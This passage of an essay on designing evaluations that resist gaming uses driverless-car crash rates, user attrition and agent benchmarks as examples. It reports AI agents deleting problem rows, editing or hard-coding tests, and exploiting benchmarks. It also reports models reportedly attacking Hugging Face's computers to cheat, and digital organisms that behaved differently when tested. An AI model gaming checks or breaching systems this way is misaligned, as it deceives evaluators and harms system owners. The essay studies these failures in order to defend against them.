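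Their remedy is to train the model to minimize the worst average error across a range of possible user populations, not just the current one. This gives more weight to users with high errors, even if the company doesn't know which groups they belong to. It limits the average error of every group above a chosen minimum size, and it improved minority users' satisfaction in a text autocomplete task with paid online workers. But to protect smaller groups, the company has to prepare for populations very different from its current users, and no training method can protect a group that has almost vanished from the data. In the same year, Liu and colleagues showed that fairness rules applied at a single moment don't guarantee fairness over time.

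The simulation assumes that people leave because of errors, so it doesn't show how often they do in real services. People may stay with a bad service because they have no alternative, or leave a good one because of the price. To find out, a company could list everyone who joined in January and ask those who had left by December why.

### Driverless cars on easier roads

A driverless-car company can lower its rate of injury crashes per mile by withdrawing from difficult roads. Suppose its cars have 9 injury crashes in 9 million miles on easy roads and 11 in 1 million miles on difficult roads. That is 20 crashes in 10 million miles, or 2 per million. If the company leaves the difficult roads, its rate drops to 1 per million, although its cars drive no better than before.

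Whether anyone is safer depends on how people make those trips instead. The table assumes human drivers take over all the miles on the difficult roads.

| | Company's crashes per million miles | Total crashes over all 10 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Before withdrawal | 2.0 | 20 |
| After, if humans have 8 crashes per million difficult miles | 1.0 | 17 |
| After, if humans have 14 | 1.0 | 23 |

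The withdrawal prevents three crashes if human drivers are better on those roads and causes three if they are worse, but the company's own rate is the same either way.

A comparison with human drivers can be misleading for the same reason. Suppose humans have 1.5 crashes per million miles on the easy roads and 14 on the difficult ones, which averages 2.75 over the original 10 million miles. The company's new rate of 1.0 is 64% below that average but 33% below the human rate on the same easy roads. The fair comparison is with humans on the same roads, at the same times of day and in the same weather, because a company can also lower its rate by not driving in snow.

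A road that is hard for software isn't always dangerous per mile. Motorways generally have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so a company that stops driving on them could raise its overall crash rate. Miles without passengers also complicate the rate, because they add to the denominator while nobody in the car can be hurt.

### Designing a count that resists removal

An evaluator should list the cases before the system can influence which ones are included, and keep all of them in the denominator. To fix the ledger check, Bhardwaj and colleagues recorded the identity of every original transaction and required each one to be present at the end. This is better than only checking that the ledger isn't empty, because an agent could pass that check by deleting just the problematic rows. For driverless cars, the list should contain the trips people request, including those the company declines.

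In deployment, fixed lists go out of date and leave out people who never applied. In testing, the answers may leak. Rogero describes an audit by the software company Cursor, in which an AI reviewer judged that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes on a coding benchmark came from retrieving a known solution. An evaluator can keep the list secret and replace it between tests, but this makes results harder to compare.

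Evaluators should also report every missing case with its cause, because a refusal, a crash and a discarded run mean different things. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular benchmarks, and none met all their reporting standards. The log can be wrong about why a case is missing. In one of Bhardwaj and colleagues' tasks, the log recorded that an agent had used up all its attempts and failed, when a configuration error had prevented it from starting.

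Counting each missing case as the worst possible outcome, as worst-case bounds do, removes the benefit of making it disappear. Thaman's benchmark counts timeouts and crashes as failures, so GenProg's sleeping programs would have gained nothing. But the rule is unfair when the test is broken. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 web-browser tasks in the OSWorld benchmark, which lowered one agent's measured performance by 28 percentage points. Running a known correct solution first would reveal such faults. Zhong and colleagues also ran an empty answer when they checked their altered tasks, which would catch tests that can be passed by doing nothing.

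Worst-case scoring also discourages correct refusals. In the chatbot example, answering a difficult question carries a 30% risk of harm, but a refusal counts as certain harm, so the chatbot would score better by answering everything. The evaluator can exempt questions the chatbot should refuse, if someone else chooses them in advance.

Requiring a minimum amount of useful work makes it harder for a system to look safe by doing nothing. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. Ofria tested each mutant separately and eliminated any that reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing during it, but they reproduced as before outside it. Ofria could have caught them by also requiring a minimum reproduction rate in the test.

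The minimum has to apply to difficult cases separately. If the chatbot needed 890 safe answers in total, it could refuse every difficult question and still pass with 891. But a minimum for difficult questions can cause harm. To give 60 safe answers at its current level of skill, the chatbot would have to attempt about 86 difficult questions and give about 26 harmful answers. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that their own checks reject good work if the minimum is too high, and they recommend reporting both how often a check accepts bad work and how often it rejects good work.

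Finally, the system shouldn't be able to alter the count. Hiding the tests reduced cheating in *ImpossibleBench* to nearly zero, but agents also did worse on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped agents from editing the tests, though they could still hard-code answers. In Thaman's benchmark, a set of protections that included stricter scoring and less access to files cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs without significantly reducing task success. Weak protection may achieve little. Zhu and colleagues found a benchmark that kept its tests in a password-protected archive, which an agent could overwrite without knowing the password.

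More capable systems may get past stronger barriers. Rogero reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given. Better security can help protect a file of test answers, and an evaluator can keep the system from controlling the list of patients or users and the follow-up. But the evaluator can't isolate the people themselves, because a system that treats or advises people has to be able to affect them, including whether they stay.
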